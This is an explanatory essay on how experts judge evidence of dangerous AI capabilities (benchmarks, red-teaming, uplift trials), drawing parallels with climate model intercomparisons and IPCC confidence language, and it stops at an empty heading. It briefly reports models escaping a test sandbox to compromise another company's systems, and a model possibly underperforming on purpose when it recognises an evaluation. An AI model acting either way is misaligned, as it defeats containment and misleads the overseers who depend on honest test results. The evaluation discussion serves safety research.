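# How domain experts and AI safety researchers agree on evidence of dangerous AI capabilities

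## Background: capability evidence and the communities that judge it

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. AI companies run these tests on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), usually before release, and government institutes and outside research groups run their own. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, how tightly to restrict its answers, and how heavily to guard it against theft.

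*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gave the idea much of its present form. Its twenty-one authors, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, distinguished what a model can do from what it is inclined to do, and called for tests of both. They used "extreme" to mean harm on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. As a rule of thumb, they proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient to cause harm on that scale, assuming somebody misused it or the model itself pursued the wrong goals.

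Few people can judge such a test alone, because it requires knowing both what making a weapon involves and how language models behave under testing. Experts in these two subjects come from fields with different evidential norms, or working rules about how much and what kind of evidence a claim needs. A virologist and a machine-learning researcher can agree that a test score is accurate and still disagree about whether it shows any danger.

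### The working vocabulary

An evaluation should start from a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, by what steps, and where AI would help. OpenAI's safety framework requires one for any capability it tracks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the rule: "It must be possible to identify a causal pathway for a severe harm". For biology, OpenAI divides that pathway into five stages, from first idea to release, and tests whether an AI model supplies critical information at each.

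Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the AI than with the tools they already had. Search engines already return a great deal of biology, so a model that repeats textbook material gives little uplift, however alarming the material looks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that leading organisations define the term differently. RAND, a US research institute, counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Security Institute defines it in terms of bad actors and harmful tasks. Anthropic uses it in much the same way but gives no method for measuring it. OpenAI rarely used the term, and when it did, it meant the improvement of one model version over another.

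Elicitation is testers' effort to get the best performance a model can give. They may write better prompts, add tools, train the model further, or use a copy that seldom refuses. They need to do this because nobody can tell from a model's design what it can do. Shevlane and colleagues recount that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed considerably better when prompted to reason step by step.

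A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, gives a typical example: the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than a hundred independent experts, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

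### Four kinds of evidence

The cheapest evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks on which developers score models. Anyone with access can rerun a benchmark, and it puts different models on one scale next to a baseline, such as the average score of human experts. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a model that answers 60 percent of a set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on more questions from the same pool. The problems attackers face don't come from that pool, so the score may not predict how well the model would do on them. Scores can also mislead for more ordinary reasons: questions leak into training data, a refusal is mistaken for ignorance, two companies score the same test differently, or every new model comes close to full marks and the test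 no longer separates them. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges all of these problems and adds that developers often do too little to check whether a benchmark measures what they think it measures.

In expert red-teaming, specialists play the part of an attacker and try to get harmful help from the model. They can follow up a half-right answer, spot a wrong answer that reads well, and try approaches that no question-writer thought of. The result is a judgement that depends on which specialists took part. Without a control group, a red-teamer who gets an alarming answer cannot say how much longer it would have taken to find in a library. Experts also know what to ask, which a novice may not.

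An uplift trial compares people who have AI access with a control group without it. If access is assigned at random, a difference too large for chance to explain must come from the model. The threats to this inference are mostly practical. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting guideline (an agreed list of what a study report must disclose), notes that search engines now have AI built in, that control participants can use a chatbot after hours, and that participants who know each other talk. Any of these can shrink the measured difference, and a small sample makes the remaining difference hard to detect. A trial can also make both groups look more capable than they would be in a real attack, because the organisers give participants a defined goal, materials and a laboratory, and a real attacker would have to find all three.

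The evidence closest to the feared event is a demonstration on a real or realistic system, in which the model, or a person using it, carries out the harmful act or a harmless substitute for it. One happened by accident in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that models being tested had escaped their isolated environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the episode as an early case of dangerous ability and loss of control occurring together. The incident leaves little room to dispute that such models can attack a live network, but one incident cannot show how often they would succeed, or for whom. Legal and ethical limits rule out the most informative demonstrations in biology.

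### What each community accepts as proof

Machine-learning researchers usually look for evidence in scores on a common test. Their field has long measured progress by comparing published scores on the same data, and they give little weight to results that nobody else can reproduce. Some researchers criticize this practice. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Technical researchers tended to value studies of human participants less than others did, but many of the technical interviewees also objected to reducing something complicated to one number. "People have this obsession with a single metric," one interviewee said. Most respondents were academics, and the team recruited mainly through one conference, so the pattern may not hold inside AI companies.

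Laboratory biologists trust controlled experiments, in which they change one thing, hold the rest constant, repeat the test, and see whether another laboratory gets the same result. They also know that correct written protocols often fail at the bench. Much of their work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to put into words. Before believing *in silico* (computer-based) evidence about whether a model can help someone grow a virus, a biologist will want to see people try it in a wet lab, where they work with physical biological materials.

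Even people who run experiments disagree about how to interpret them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, a tenth of the customary 0.05. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), written after its researchers tried to run volunteers through a protocol, argues that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies and that researchers should instead aim for a rich description of how people's behaviour changes with the AI. It argues this partly because nobody currently uses these studies to make a go or no-go decision. That seems too relaxed, since a developer with a capability threshold faces a very similar decision.

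Biosecurity analysts, who advise on how to prevent outbreaks and attacks, have few past attacks from which to calculate rates, so they reason from plausible pathways and worst cases. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares what different actors gain from AI. A lone actor gains information and troubleshooting help but still lacks expertise and struggles with the physical work. An organised group can pool skills and act on the same information, while an insider gets around checks that model safeguards do not affect. States gain less in relative terms because they already employ experts, though a modest improvement to a well-equipped programme could matter more in absolute terms. CSIS describes the same idea as a ladder on which every actor already has some rungs, and the danger depends on which rungs AI adds and which are still missing. Plausible pathways are easy to construct,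 however, and one that looks complete on paper can fail at a step nobody listed.

Security engineers give little weight to a claim that a program has a vulnerability until somebody supplies working code that exploits it. That code settles most of the argument because others can run it. This standard is practical for software because an engineer can copy the target, attack the copy many times and throw it away. Security engineers also tend to be wary of puzzle-style benchmarks. In the usual format, the "capture the flag" exercise, a model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, which is only part of what a real intrusion requires.

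Chemists and arms inspectors ask for confirmed identification. An inspector who reports that a state has used a banned weapon must name the substance and support the finding with evidence that the state's own chemists cannot easily dismiss. Inspectors therefore seal samples, record everyone who handles them, and send them to separate laboratories for analysis by more than one method. This norm suits questions about physical substances, but a model's ability to give chemical advice leaves no sample to analyze.

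AI safety researchers want warning of dangerous capabilities before they cause harm. Shevlane and colleagues asked developers to test smaller models before a large training run, forecast what the larger model would be able to do, and test again at intervals during training. By this standard, a conclusive result after release is too late, so an indirect sign that arrives in time is worth having. Barnett and Thiergart, themselves safety researchers, doubt that a milder ability will always appear before the dangerous one, or long enough before it for anyone to react.

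### Ruling in and ruling out

To rule a capability in is to show that a model has it, and to rule it out is to show that the model lacks it. The second is much harder, for a logical reason. Write s(e) for the model's performance on a task under elicitation method e. The model's capability C is the best performance that any method would draw out:

C = max s(e), taken over all methods e.

Testers try a handful of methods, each of which gives a result s(e) ≤ C. One success sets a lower bound on capability, but no number of failures sets an upper bound, because the next method may do better. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 percent of the vulnerabilities of one common type. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts.

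The problem is somewhat easier for misuse, because only the methods that attackers could use matter. Testers then have to be better at elicitation than the attackers, which Barnett and Thiergart think is likely if the attackers are amateurs and doubtful if they are states. Testers lose much of their advantage if a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leak or are released publicly. *Safety Cases* (2024) concludes that a developer who argues that a model is safe because it can't cause the harm must show a large margin of safety, since later tools may make the model more capable. Models are also increasingly able to tell tests apart from real use. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests that a dip in the uplift results of Claude Opus 4.6 could reflect poor elicitation, since a model that recognises a trial may underperform in it.

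The asymmetry can reverse when the question is about harm. An attack requires several steps, and an attacker who cannot complete one of them fails. If experts have identified a true bottleneck and the model clearly cannot help anyone past it, that is good evidence of low risk. A model that can help has weakened only one of several obstacles. The Frontier Model Forum bases its "bottleneck assessments" on this reasoning, and concedes that experts may pick the wrong bottleneck. A high score can therefore be strong evidence that a model has a skill but weak evidence that it is dangerous. In many disputes over capability tests, one side seems to be talking about the skill and the other about the danger.

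How much proof to demand depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Missing a dangerous capability may put the model in the hands of someone willing to use it, and a developer cannot recall weights it has released. A false alarm takes a useful tool away from legitimate researchers, delays a product, and makes people more likely to ignore the next warning. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, M the harm from a miss, and F the harm from a false alarm. Precaution is worthwhile when pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently when p > F/(F + M). Two people who agree on all the facts can therefore disagree about whether to act. If one thinks a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, that person should act once p exceeds 1 percent, while someone who thinks the two are equally harmful should wait until p exceeds 50 percent.

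The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the policymaker's version of this the "evidence dilemma", in which early action may be useless or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed. In 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices develop weapons. This in effect put the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe. A strict significance level does the opposite, because it guards against false alarms but makes a small trial more likely to miss a real effect.

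### One result, four readings

Take an invented case. A developer gives its new model a written test in which each question describes a laboratory experiment that has gone wrong and asks for the cause. The model gets 60 percent right, and specialists answering questions in their own field average 40. (On a real virology test, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* puts frontier models at about 52 percent and experts at about 22.)

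A machine-learning researcher concludes that the model has overtaken specialists at this kind of troubleshooting, and wants to know whether the questions leaked into its training data. A laboratory biologist concludes that the model knows a lot, but not that a beginner could carry out its advice. A beginner might not notice the fault in the first place, whereas the test included a clear description of it. A biosecurity analyst considers someone with training and a laboratory but no experienced colleague to consult. The model may have reduced an obstacle for that person, so the analyst wants safeguards aimed at such cases. An AI safety researcher treats the 60 percent as a lower bound. This researcher can no longer rule out danger on the grounds that the model cannot troubleshoot, and thinks a proper trial might take so long that a stronger model would be released before it ended.

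All four can be right because they are answering different questions. A trial would not necessarily lead them to agree. CSIS cites a real trial with 153 participants, in which mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether people completed a multistage laboratory task. The biologist can take that as an answer about novices, and the safety researcher can reply that it concerns last year's models.

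### How groups cooperate without agreeing

Scientists have worked across such divides before. The historian Peter Galison explained how in *Trading Zone*, using an idea from anthropology that two peoples can agree on rules of exchange even if they disagree about what the goods mean or what the exchange itself is. He called the place where this happens a trading zone, and a leading example was the wartime radar laboratory at MIT. Accurate radar needed short waves, but Galison explains that ordinary radio parts were about as long as the waves and so became antennas. The engineers' methods were useless at these wavelengths, and the physicists struggled to apply electromagnetic theory to the new hollow copper components because the components were so complex.

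*What can particle physicists count on?* (Galison, 1999) describes how physicists and engineers slowly built a working language, or pidgin. The physicists, who had more power, supplied the concepts, and the engineers supplied the rules for combining them. Physicists understood an "equivalent circuit" as standing for field theory, while engineers treated it as an extension of their radio toolkit, and both could calculate with it. By the end of the war, the pidgin had become a field of its own, microwave physics. "Uplift" looks like a pidgin word at an earlier stage. A virologist and a company's safety team can plan a study around it, but figures are hard to compare between organisations that mean different things by it.

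Groups that don't share a language can sometimes cooperate through a shared object. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley from 1907 to 1939. The museum relied on its director, a patron, university administrators, amateur collectors and trappers, who all had their own reasons for taking part. A specimen could be income to a trapper and data to the director, provided it arrived in good condition with the right notes. Star and Griesemer called such things boundary objects, meaning objects that each group can use in its own way but that stay recognisably the same as they pass between groups. Star (2010), in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, later complained that readers had focused on this flexibility and neglected the working arrangements around the object. A benchmark can be a boundary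 object in this sense when a company uses it to decide when to apply safeguards and a virologist uses it to check practical knowledge. On Star's stricter account, the groups also need agreed procedures for running the benchmark and interpreting its results.

In 2002 the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans described people who learn another field's language without learning to do its work. They called this interactional expertise, to distinguish it from the contributory expertise of those who do the work. Collins had spent years among physicists searching for gravitational waves, and could discuss their experiments competently but could not run one. People gain interactional expertise through long conversation with practitioners, and cannot get it from books alone. It proved useful in the early development of MRI scanning, when surgeons saw a lesion where an engineer would have recognised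 an artefact of how they were using the machine. It took someone versed in both physics and surgery to clear up the confusion.

Evaluation teams need such people to tell benchmark designers which wrong answers would stop an experiment. The distinction also makes the biologist's complaint about written tests more precise. A high score on troubleshooting questions shows that a model can talk like a virologist, while an uplift trial tests whether such talk can give someone else contributory expertise.

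## Climate models from 1982: a common experiment

Climate scientists argued over what a computer model can prove long before anyone tested a chatbot for dangerous knowledge. A climate model calculates how air, heat and moisture move around the planet, and people use it mainly to project a future climate that nobody can observe yet. Durack, Taylor and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)* that, until about 1990, modelling groups and their close collaborators typically analysed their own models. Each group also chose its own experiments, so when two models gave different results, an outsider could rarely tell whether the difference came from the models or from how each group had set up its run.

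### Radiation codes and the missing measurements

The first big comparison began in 1982 and covered only the radiation code, a component of every climate model. This code calculates how much heat the air absorbs and gives off at each height, which is how extra carbon dioxide warms the simulated planet. The organisers had many groups run their codes on the same idealised atmospheres. Durack and colleagues report that the results for infrared radiation under a cloudless sky differed by 30 to 70 watts per square metre. By comparison, doubling carbon dioxide changes the planet's energy balance by roughly 4 watts per square metre.

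Ellingson, Ellis and Fels (1991) report in *The Intercomparison of Radiation Codes Used in Climate Models* that 38 research groups sent in 41 sets of results, though few completed all 55 clear-sky cases. The most detailed codes work "line by line", adding up the absorption of each spectral line, which is far too slow for use inside a climate model. These codes agreed to within 1 percent. The simplified codes used in climate models differed by 10 to 20 percent on the main flows of radiation. They differed by 30 to 40 percent on how those flows respond to a change in carbon dioxide or water vapour, which matters more for predicting warming.

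Some of the disagreement came from coding mistakes and outdated spectral data, which workshops in 1984 and 1986 exposed. The organisers gave participants about a year to revise their results. More codes then came close to the line-by-line results, but the overall spread hardly changed. Ellingson and colleagues recommended that nobody accept a code as accurate until it had been tested against these cases, and they published the data needed to do so.

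They were more cautious about the line-by-line codes, because good agreement between these codes might only reflect "a common set of unverified assumptions". Two of the leading codes used the same formula for water vapour's absorption between its spectral lines, and a rival formula gave markedly different cooling rates. The same worry arises when an AI developer checks one model's answers against another model trained on much the same text.

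The comparison was most useful for showing the field which observations it lacked. Ellingson, Shen and Warner explain in *Calibration of Radiation Codes Used in Climate Models* that existing measurements of the atmosphere could not show which codes were right, because the instruments had errors about as large as the discrepancies between the codes. The modellers therefore asked for a dedicated field campaign that would measure radiation wavelength by wavelength, since a correct total can hide errors that cancel out. This led to the Spectral Radiance Experiment, and the US Department of Energy reused much of its design for a larger programme of atmospheric measurements.

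A second project, in the late 1980s, compared 19 configurations of whole atmospheric models. Modellers had known for years that their estimates of warming differed. The organisers told every group to impose the same change in sea-surface temperature, as a stand-in for climate change, and to report simple averages for a simulated permanent July. Because the imposed change was the same, any differences in response had to come from the models. The organisers traced most of the disagreement about climate sensitivity (how much the planet warms for a given change in its energy balance) to how the models' clouds responded.

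### The AMIP protocol

The Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP) made these one-off exercises routine. An international committee of weather and climate modellers organised it from 1990, and a new office at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, the Program for Climate Model Diagnosis and Intercomparison (PCMDI), ran it. Gates (1992), in *AMIP*, distinguishes comparisons that collect existing runs from those in which everyone generates a run for the purpose. AMIP was the second kind, and Gates called standardising the simulation, "as simple as it sounds", a major step forward.

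Every group simulated the same decade, from 1 January 1979 to 31 December 1988. A longer period would have been more representative, but earlier global observations are worse. The decade also included the strong El Niño of 1982–83, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that disturbs weather around the world, which gave the models a definite event to reproduce.

PCMDI gave every group the same 120 monthly maps of observed sea-surface temperature and sea ice, which the groups used as the lower boundary of the atmosphere in their models instead of simulating the ocean. Gates describes this as a "perfect" ocean, meaning that a bad ocean model could not explain errors in the simulated rainfall. All groups also used the same solar constant, 1,365 watts per square metre, and the same carbon dioxide concentration, 345 parts per million, both close to the average for the period.

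The organisers let each group handle soil, snow and vegetation in its own way and choose its own starting weather, which would presumably stop mattering after the first month. Groups could also use different maps of surface elevation. This made it easier to take part, but left some ambiguity about why the models' results differed over land.

The experiment specified the models' outputs as well as their inputs. Each group had to supply a standard list of monthly averages, including surface temperature, cloudiness, soil moisture, and winds at three heights. The organisers also asked for a record of the model's full state every six hours, for studies nobody had thought of yet. PCMDI stored all this in a common format and began to collect matching observations.

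Running a model for ten simulated years took a lot of computer time, so PCMDI offered time on Livermore's computers and supported a visit by one representative of each group. More than thirty groups joined. According to Durack and colleagues, this was the first chance to run many of the models for more than one simulated year.

Other scientists could then examine the results through "diagnostic subprojects", each on one phenomenon, process or region. Teams sent proposals to the AMIP panel. If the panel approved one, the organisers asked the modelling groups whether they would release their data or take part in the analysis. Twenty-six subprojects went ahead. A group could refuse, so the data were not open access, but a group that had joined a public comparison would have had to explain why it was withholding its results.

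### From invited analysts to an open archive

AMIP could not predict climate change because it used a fixed ocean, and a real ocean warms along with the air. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which grew out of a 1994 workshop in California, extended the common experiment to coupled models, which simulate both the ocean and the atmosphere. Meehl, Boer and colleagues (2000), in *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)*, report that its first phase archived results from 21 models, nearly every coupled model that existed at the time. That phase tested how well the models simulated the present climate. In the second phase, groups raised carbon dioxide in their models by 1 percent a year and compared the results.

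The subprojects were meant to bring in analysts from outside the modelling community. The list of contacts for the second phase includes S. Fred Singer, a prominent sceptic of human-caused warming, for a study of how simulated warming varies with height.

The archive let researchers test whether "flux adjustment" affected climate projections. About half of the early models used this artificial correction to the heat, water or momentum passing between air and sea, which kept the simulated climate from drifting away from the real one. Critics could reasonably question whether a model that needed such help could predict anything about the future. Meehl and colleagues compared adjusted and unadjusted models and reported, as a preliminary result, that the correction did not seem to have a major effect on how models responded to rising carbon dioxide. Within a few years most models no longer needed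 the correction.

The third phase, CMIP3, which its governing group endorsed in 2003, opened its whole archive of more than 30 terabytes to any researcher or student. Analysts no longer needed an approved proposal or a modelling group's consent. Earlier phases had collected only a small part of what the models produced, and users had struggled with inconsistent files. CMIP3 set uniform formats, variable names and units.

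CMIP3 also added a simulation of the climate from about 1860 to the end of the twentieth century. Carbon dioxide never rises by exactly 1 percent a year in nature, so researchers can't use an experiment that assumes it does to tell which models are wrong, only that they disagree. They could, however, compare the historical simulation directly with thermometer records. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, came to rely heavily on the results.

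A climate model's match with the historical record is weaker evidence than it seems. *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project* (Touzé-Peiffer, Barberousse and Le Treut, 2020) explains that observations leave many of a model's settings poorly constrained, and modellers adjust these until key results come out right. For instance, they can balance the planet's energy budget by changing how fast ice crystals fall in the model. A model may then get the right answer because two errors cancel. The observations are also not fully independent of models, because most of the studies that Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues examined used a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that blends measurements with a forecasting model. If the forecasting model and the climate model share a bias, the comparison will not expose it.

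### When does a model agree with the data?

A common experiment fixes what goes into a model and what comes out, but not how closely the output has to match an observation before anyone should believe it. People who build models and people who take measurements have different instincts about this. The sociologist Mikaela Sundberg observed both groups at work in Stockholm University's meteorology department in 2003 and interviewed 19 of its researchers, students and technical staff. *Credulous Modellers and Suspicious Experimentalists?* (Sundberg, 2006) mostly covers research models and data from field campaigns, in which teams spend a limited time at one site measuring things like particles and clouds.

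Several modellers cited the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. One told Sundberg that "one single dataset that the model can't deal with" was enough to rule a model out. But she found that the modellers hardly ever ruled one out. They rarely doubted a model's core equations, which rest on established physical laws. "All the physics are in this model, so it's cool," one said. When output and data disagreed, they tended to suspect the data first, or else the model's coarse resolution.

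The experimentalists thought that modellers asked for impossible measurements. One complained that testing one kind of simulation would take "a million airplanes at the same time in the air". Modellers replied that the experimentalists' sophisticated instruments recorded details that had no equivalent in a model, while modellers needed many simple readings over a wide area. Neither side had much reason to compromise. Changing a model to fit the data takes months and can break parts that used to work, and experimentalists regarded processing data for someone else's model as dull work that brought no scientific credit.

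Modellers and experimentalists also disagreed about what counts as agreement. A modeller showed Sundberg two curves, one simulated and one measured, and said that he thought they matched but an experimentalist would not. At a workshop on field data, a modeller saw nothing happening in a plot of temperature and humidity, but conceded that at the experimentalists' level of detail it showed an inversion, a layer in which the air gets warmer with height. On another occasion, modellers interrupted an experimentalist for reading exact paths from a simulation of moving air, because they regarded those paths as rough directions.

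The two numbers are hard to compare partly because they describe different things. An instrument beside a road measures the air there, including traffic fumes, while a model gives one average value for a block of air that may be a kilometre or more across. Even a perfectly accurate instrument can therefore be a poor check on the model. A very close match can even make modellers suspicious, because they know how easily they can produce one by adjusting settings.

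Sundberg studied one department, and several of her stories about experimentalists come from modellers. Her explanation, that people learn what good evidence is from their daily work, is still persuasive because it doesn't require either side to be foolish. The groups also needed each other. Modellers wanted data, and experimentalists justified their grant applications by pointing to gaps in the models. This dependence seems to have kept them talking without leading them to agree on how close a match was sufficient.

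### The price of a common experiment

CMIP's success led to a different complaint, that the protocol had begun to determine what climate scientists work on. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues argue that each phase works as an international deadline. Every major group wants its newest and most comprehensive model ready, so simpler models, which can be better for understanding a single process, get less attention. The fifth phase took so much computing and staff time that it delayed other research at modelling centres.

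They also object that once anyone could download the output, most of the people analysing a model had not helped build it and treated it as a black box. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues reviewed 280 papers from six journals that used results from the fifth phase. They counted 98 that tried to interpret what the models did, but none that examined the models' parameterisations, the simplified formulas that stand in for clouds and other processes too small to simulate directly. AMIP's founders had wanted to find the causes of errors so that modelling groups could fix them. By this account, CMIP has made climate research more efficient without clearly making it better at explaining the climate.

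Their third objection is about what agreement among models means. CMIP includes the models whose builders volunteered, so the spread of results was never designed to cover the real range of uncertainty. The models also share code and ideas, so twenty that give a similar answer are not twenty independent pieces of evidence. The same was true of the line-by-line radiation codes.

This last objection is hard to answer, but the survey is less damaging than it sounds. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues left out papers on only one or two models, and they acknowledge that scientists who link a model's results to its inner workings usually study one model at a time. The survey therefore excluded much of the work in which such links would appear. It also cannot show what climate scientists would have done without CMIP.

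The philosopher Ryan O'Loughlin gives a partial reply in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons* (2023). He agrees that comparisons make errors hard to trace, but attributes this more to the comparisons than to the complexity of any single model, because there are many models, they are related in complicated ways, and nobody knows all of them well. He also collects cases in which scientists did find the source of a disagreement, often by physical reasoning about what could produce it. He concludes that scientists have a tacit, working understanding of their models that some philosophers have underrated. He proposes a shared repertoire of known errors to make diagnosis easier, though he expects it to be difficult to build.

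CMIP's organisers had already changed some of this. For the sixth phase, they built the project around three scientific questions and made simulations of future emissions voluntary, and a side project now compares simple models with complex ones. Even so, a common test for AI models could have the same steering effect. Developers work on what the test measures, and researchers can become very good at running it before they ask whether it is still the right test.

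### AI climate models under the older rules

In late 2024 two researchers, Nikolay Koldunov and Christian Lessig, proposed running the old experiment with AI models. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics, and the best now rival conventional forecasts with a fraction of the computing power. Several groups had begun using them as climate models, simulating years at a time. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) reported the first results, for eight models from six groups, including teams at Google, NVIDIA and the Allen Institute for AI. Some of the models are hybrids that keep a physics-based core and learn the rest.

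The protocol follows AMIP closely. Each model simulated the atmosphere five times up to the end of 2024, using observed sea-surface temperatures and sea ice. Groups submitted their output under CMIP's naming rules so that climate scientists could use their existing software, and the organisers put the complete dataset online.

The organisers added rules needed only for models that learn from data. Groups could train only on one reanalysis, ERA5, from 1979 to 2014, leaving the next ten years for testing. They also had to withhold carbon dioxide as an input. Its concentration rises so steadily that a model can use it to identify the year, and so memorise when each big El Niño occurred without learning what caused it. One group, from the University of Washington and NVIDIA, submitted an existing model whose training data ran to mid-2016. Henn and colleagues accepted it and disclosed that it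 had been trained on a year and a half of the test period.

The AI models did well on the historical climate. Most had smaller average errors than the conventional physics-based model that Henn and colleagues used for comparison, and most were slightly closer to ERA5 in their response to El Niño. The comparison of average errors somewhat favors the AI models, because they were trained on ERA5 and the conventional model was not. They did less well on warming trends, which most underestimated to some degree, and three clearly underestimated the extra warming of 2015 to 2024.

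The models gave different results when the organisers raised the temperature of the whole sea surface by 2 and then 4 degrees, far outside the training data. Physics-based models warm everywhere in this test, and more over land than over sea. Google's hybrid and the Washington model came fairly close to that pattern. Two related models warmed but missed the extra warming over land. The remaining three, which had also fallen short on recent warming, implausibly cooled the land. A poor historical trend was therefore a useful warning sign, but models with a good one could still get the response to warmer seas wrong.

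One of the three came from the Allen Institute, where the lead author both trained that model and evaluated all eight. The model did badly, which is mildly reassuring given this conflict of interest. An earlier version that received carbon dioxide as an input had captured the historical warming, so the rule against that input probably explains the model's weak trend. The protocol's rule prevents cheating, but it also removes the main cause of the warming that the model has to reproduce.

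Nobody could have predicted any of this from how well the models forecast weather. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), several of whom helped build models in the comparison, point out in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* that developers usually train such models to reduce forecast errors over a few days, whereas climate consists of statistics over many years. If a model adds 0.001 degrees of false warming at each six-hour step, the error after five days is 0.02 degrees, which no forecaster would notice. If nothing corrects it, the error reaches about 1.5 degrees after a year. Greenhouse gases also warm the air only slightly at each step, but persistently, so a model can nearly ignore them and still forecast the weather a few days ahead very well.

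The historical record is of limited help because it contains only one run of the real climate, in which greenhouse gases and other influences changed together. A model can learn that they changed together without learning what each one does. Beucler and colleagues therefore want AI climate models to take each influence as a separate input that a tester can vary alone, and they consider success in an AMIP-style run necessary but insufficient.

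Short forecasts can still expose faults that would also spoil a climate simulation. When developers of CliMA, a hybrid climate model, entered it in a forecasting competition, errors in its treatment of sea ice and the upper atmosphere showed up within days or weeks, and many of the fixes stayed in the climate version. But short forecasts don't test how a model responds to a much warmer ocean. That response can only be compared with the predictions of physics-based models, which can't yet be checked against observations of such a climate. In CMIP's sixth phase, those models still disagreed widely about how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause.

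## The IPCC from 1990: common words for confidence

CMIP gave climate modellers a common experiment, and the IPCC had the job of telling governments how far to believe the results. It published its first assessment in 1990. Volunteer scientists write its reports in three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate, Working Group II the effects of climate change and how people can adapt to them, and Working Group III mitigation, mainly ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions.

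At first each group described uncertainty in its own way. In 1990 the physical scientists began their summary with what they were certain of, then listed what they were confident about. Their second report, in 1996, concluded that "the balance of evidence suggests" a discernible human influence on the climate. Government delegates and scientists had worked out that phrase in a plenary meeting, and nobody defined how strongly the evidence had to favor a conclusion for the phrase to apply.

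### Why the groups differed

*Agreeing to disagree* (Swart, Bernstein and colleagues, 2008) traces the differences to the evidence each group had and the habits of its disciplines. The physical scientists had long, worldwide records of temperature and gas concentrations. They tended to think of uncertainty as measurement error, which they could estimate by repeating the measurement. Working Group II had shorter records with gaps in coverage and no globally agreed definitions, and it needed many assumptions to connect a change in an ecosystem to a change in climate. Its authors were more open about reporting their own degree of belief.

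The economists and other social scientists of Working Group III faced a different kind of uncertainty, which more data can't remove. Future emissions depend on what people decide to do, and some of them will decide after reading the report. Swart and colleagues counted words in the three reports of 2001 and found "uncertain" about three times as often in the physical science report as in Working Group III's report on mitigation. "Risk" was most common in the report on impacts, and "choice" in the one on mitigation.

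### Three guidance notes

Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first common guidance in 2000, for the IPCC's third assessment. They set out seven steps, from listing the main uncertainties behind a finding to writing a "traceable account" of how the authors reached their estimate. They offered a five-level confidence scale with probabilities attached, and four phrases, such as "well established" and "speculative", to describe the state of the evidence.

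Most authors skipped the steps in the guidance and argued about the words. Working Group II largely adopted the confidence scale. Working Group I made its own likelihood scale. Working Group III, with a few exceptions, ignored the guidance because its authors felt it did not fit their kind of uncertainty. Swart and colleagues suggest that authors were short of time, and that choosing terms from a table let them keep working much as before.

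In one case, the physical scientists estimated from observations and models that there was a better than 90 percent chance, or "very likely", that human activity had left a significant mark on the climate. They lowered this to "likely", or better than 66 percent, because they did not fully trust the models. The report did not explain the change, which became known only when a researcher later studied how the scientists had worked.

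For its fourth assessment, the IPCC (2005) issued a four-page note with three scales. Authors could rate the amount of evidence and the level of expert agreement, state their confidence as odds ("high" meant about 8 chances in 10 of being correct), or give the likelihood of an outcome. The IPCC also told them to be only as precise as their knowledge allowed. If they knew only the direction of a change, they should explain why they expected it, and they should give a probability only if they had grounds for one.

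All three groups used the note in 2007, but each favoured a different scale. Working Group I mostly used likelihood and Working Group II mostly used confidence. Working Group III used only the ratings of evidence and agreement, but this was still the first method its authors had in common. Authors sometimes mixed up confidence and likelihood because both were probabilities. The 2007 summary on impacts called it "likely" that human-caused warming had affected many natural systems, and then expressed "high confidence" in nearly the same statement, so readers could not tell whether these were one judgement or two.

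In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by national science academies, recommended in an outside review that all three groups adopt Working Group III's ratings as their standard. Working Group III had ignored the first guidance, but its ratings became the basis for the third.

### The 2010 scheme

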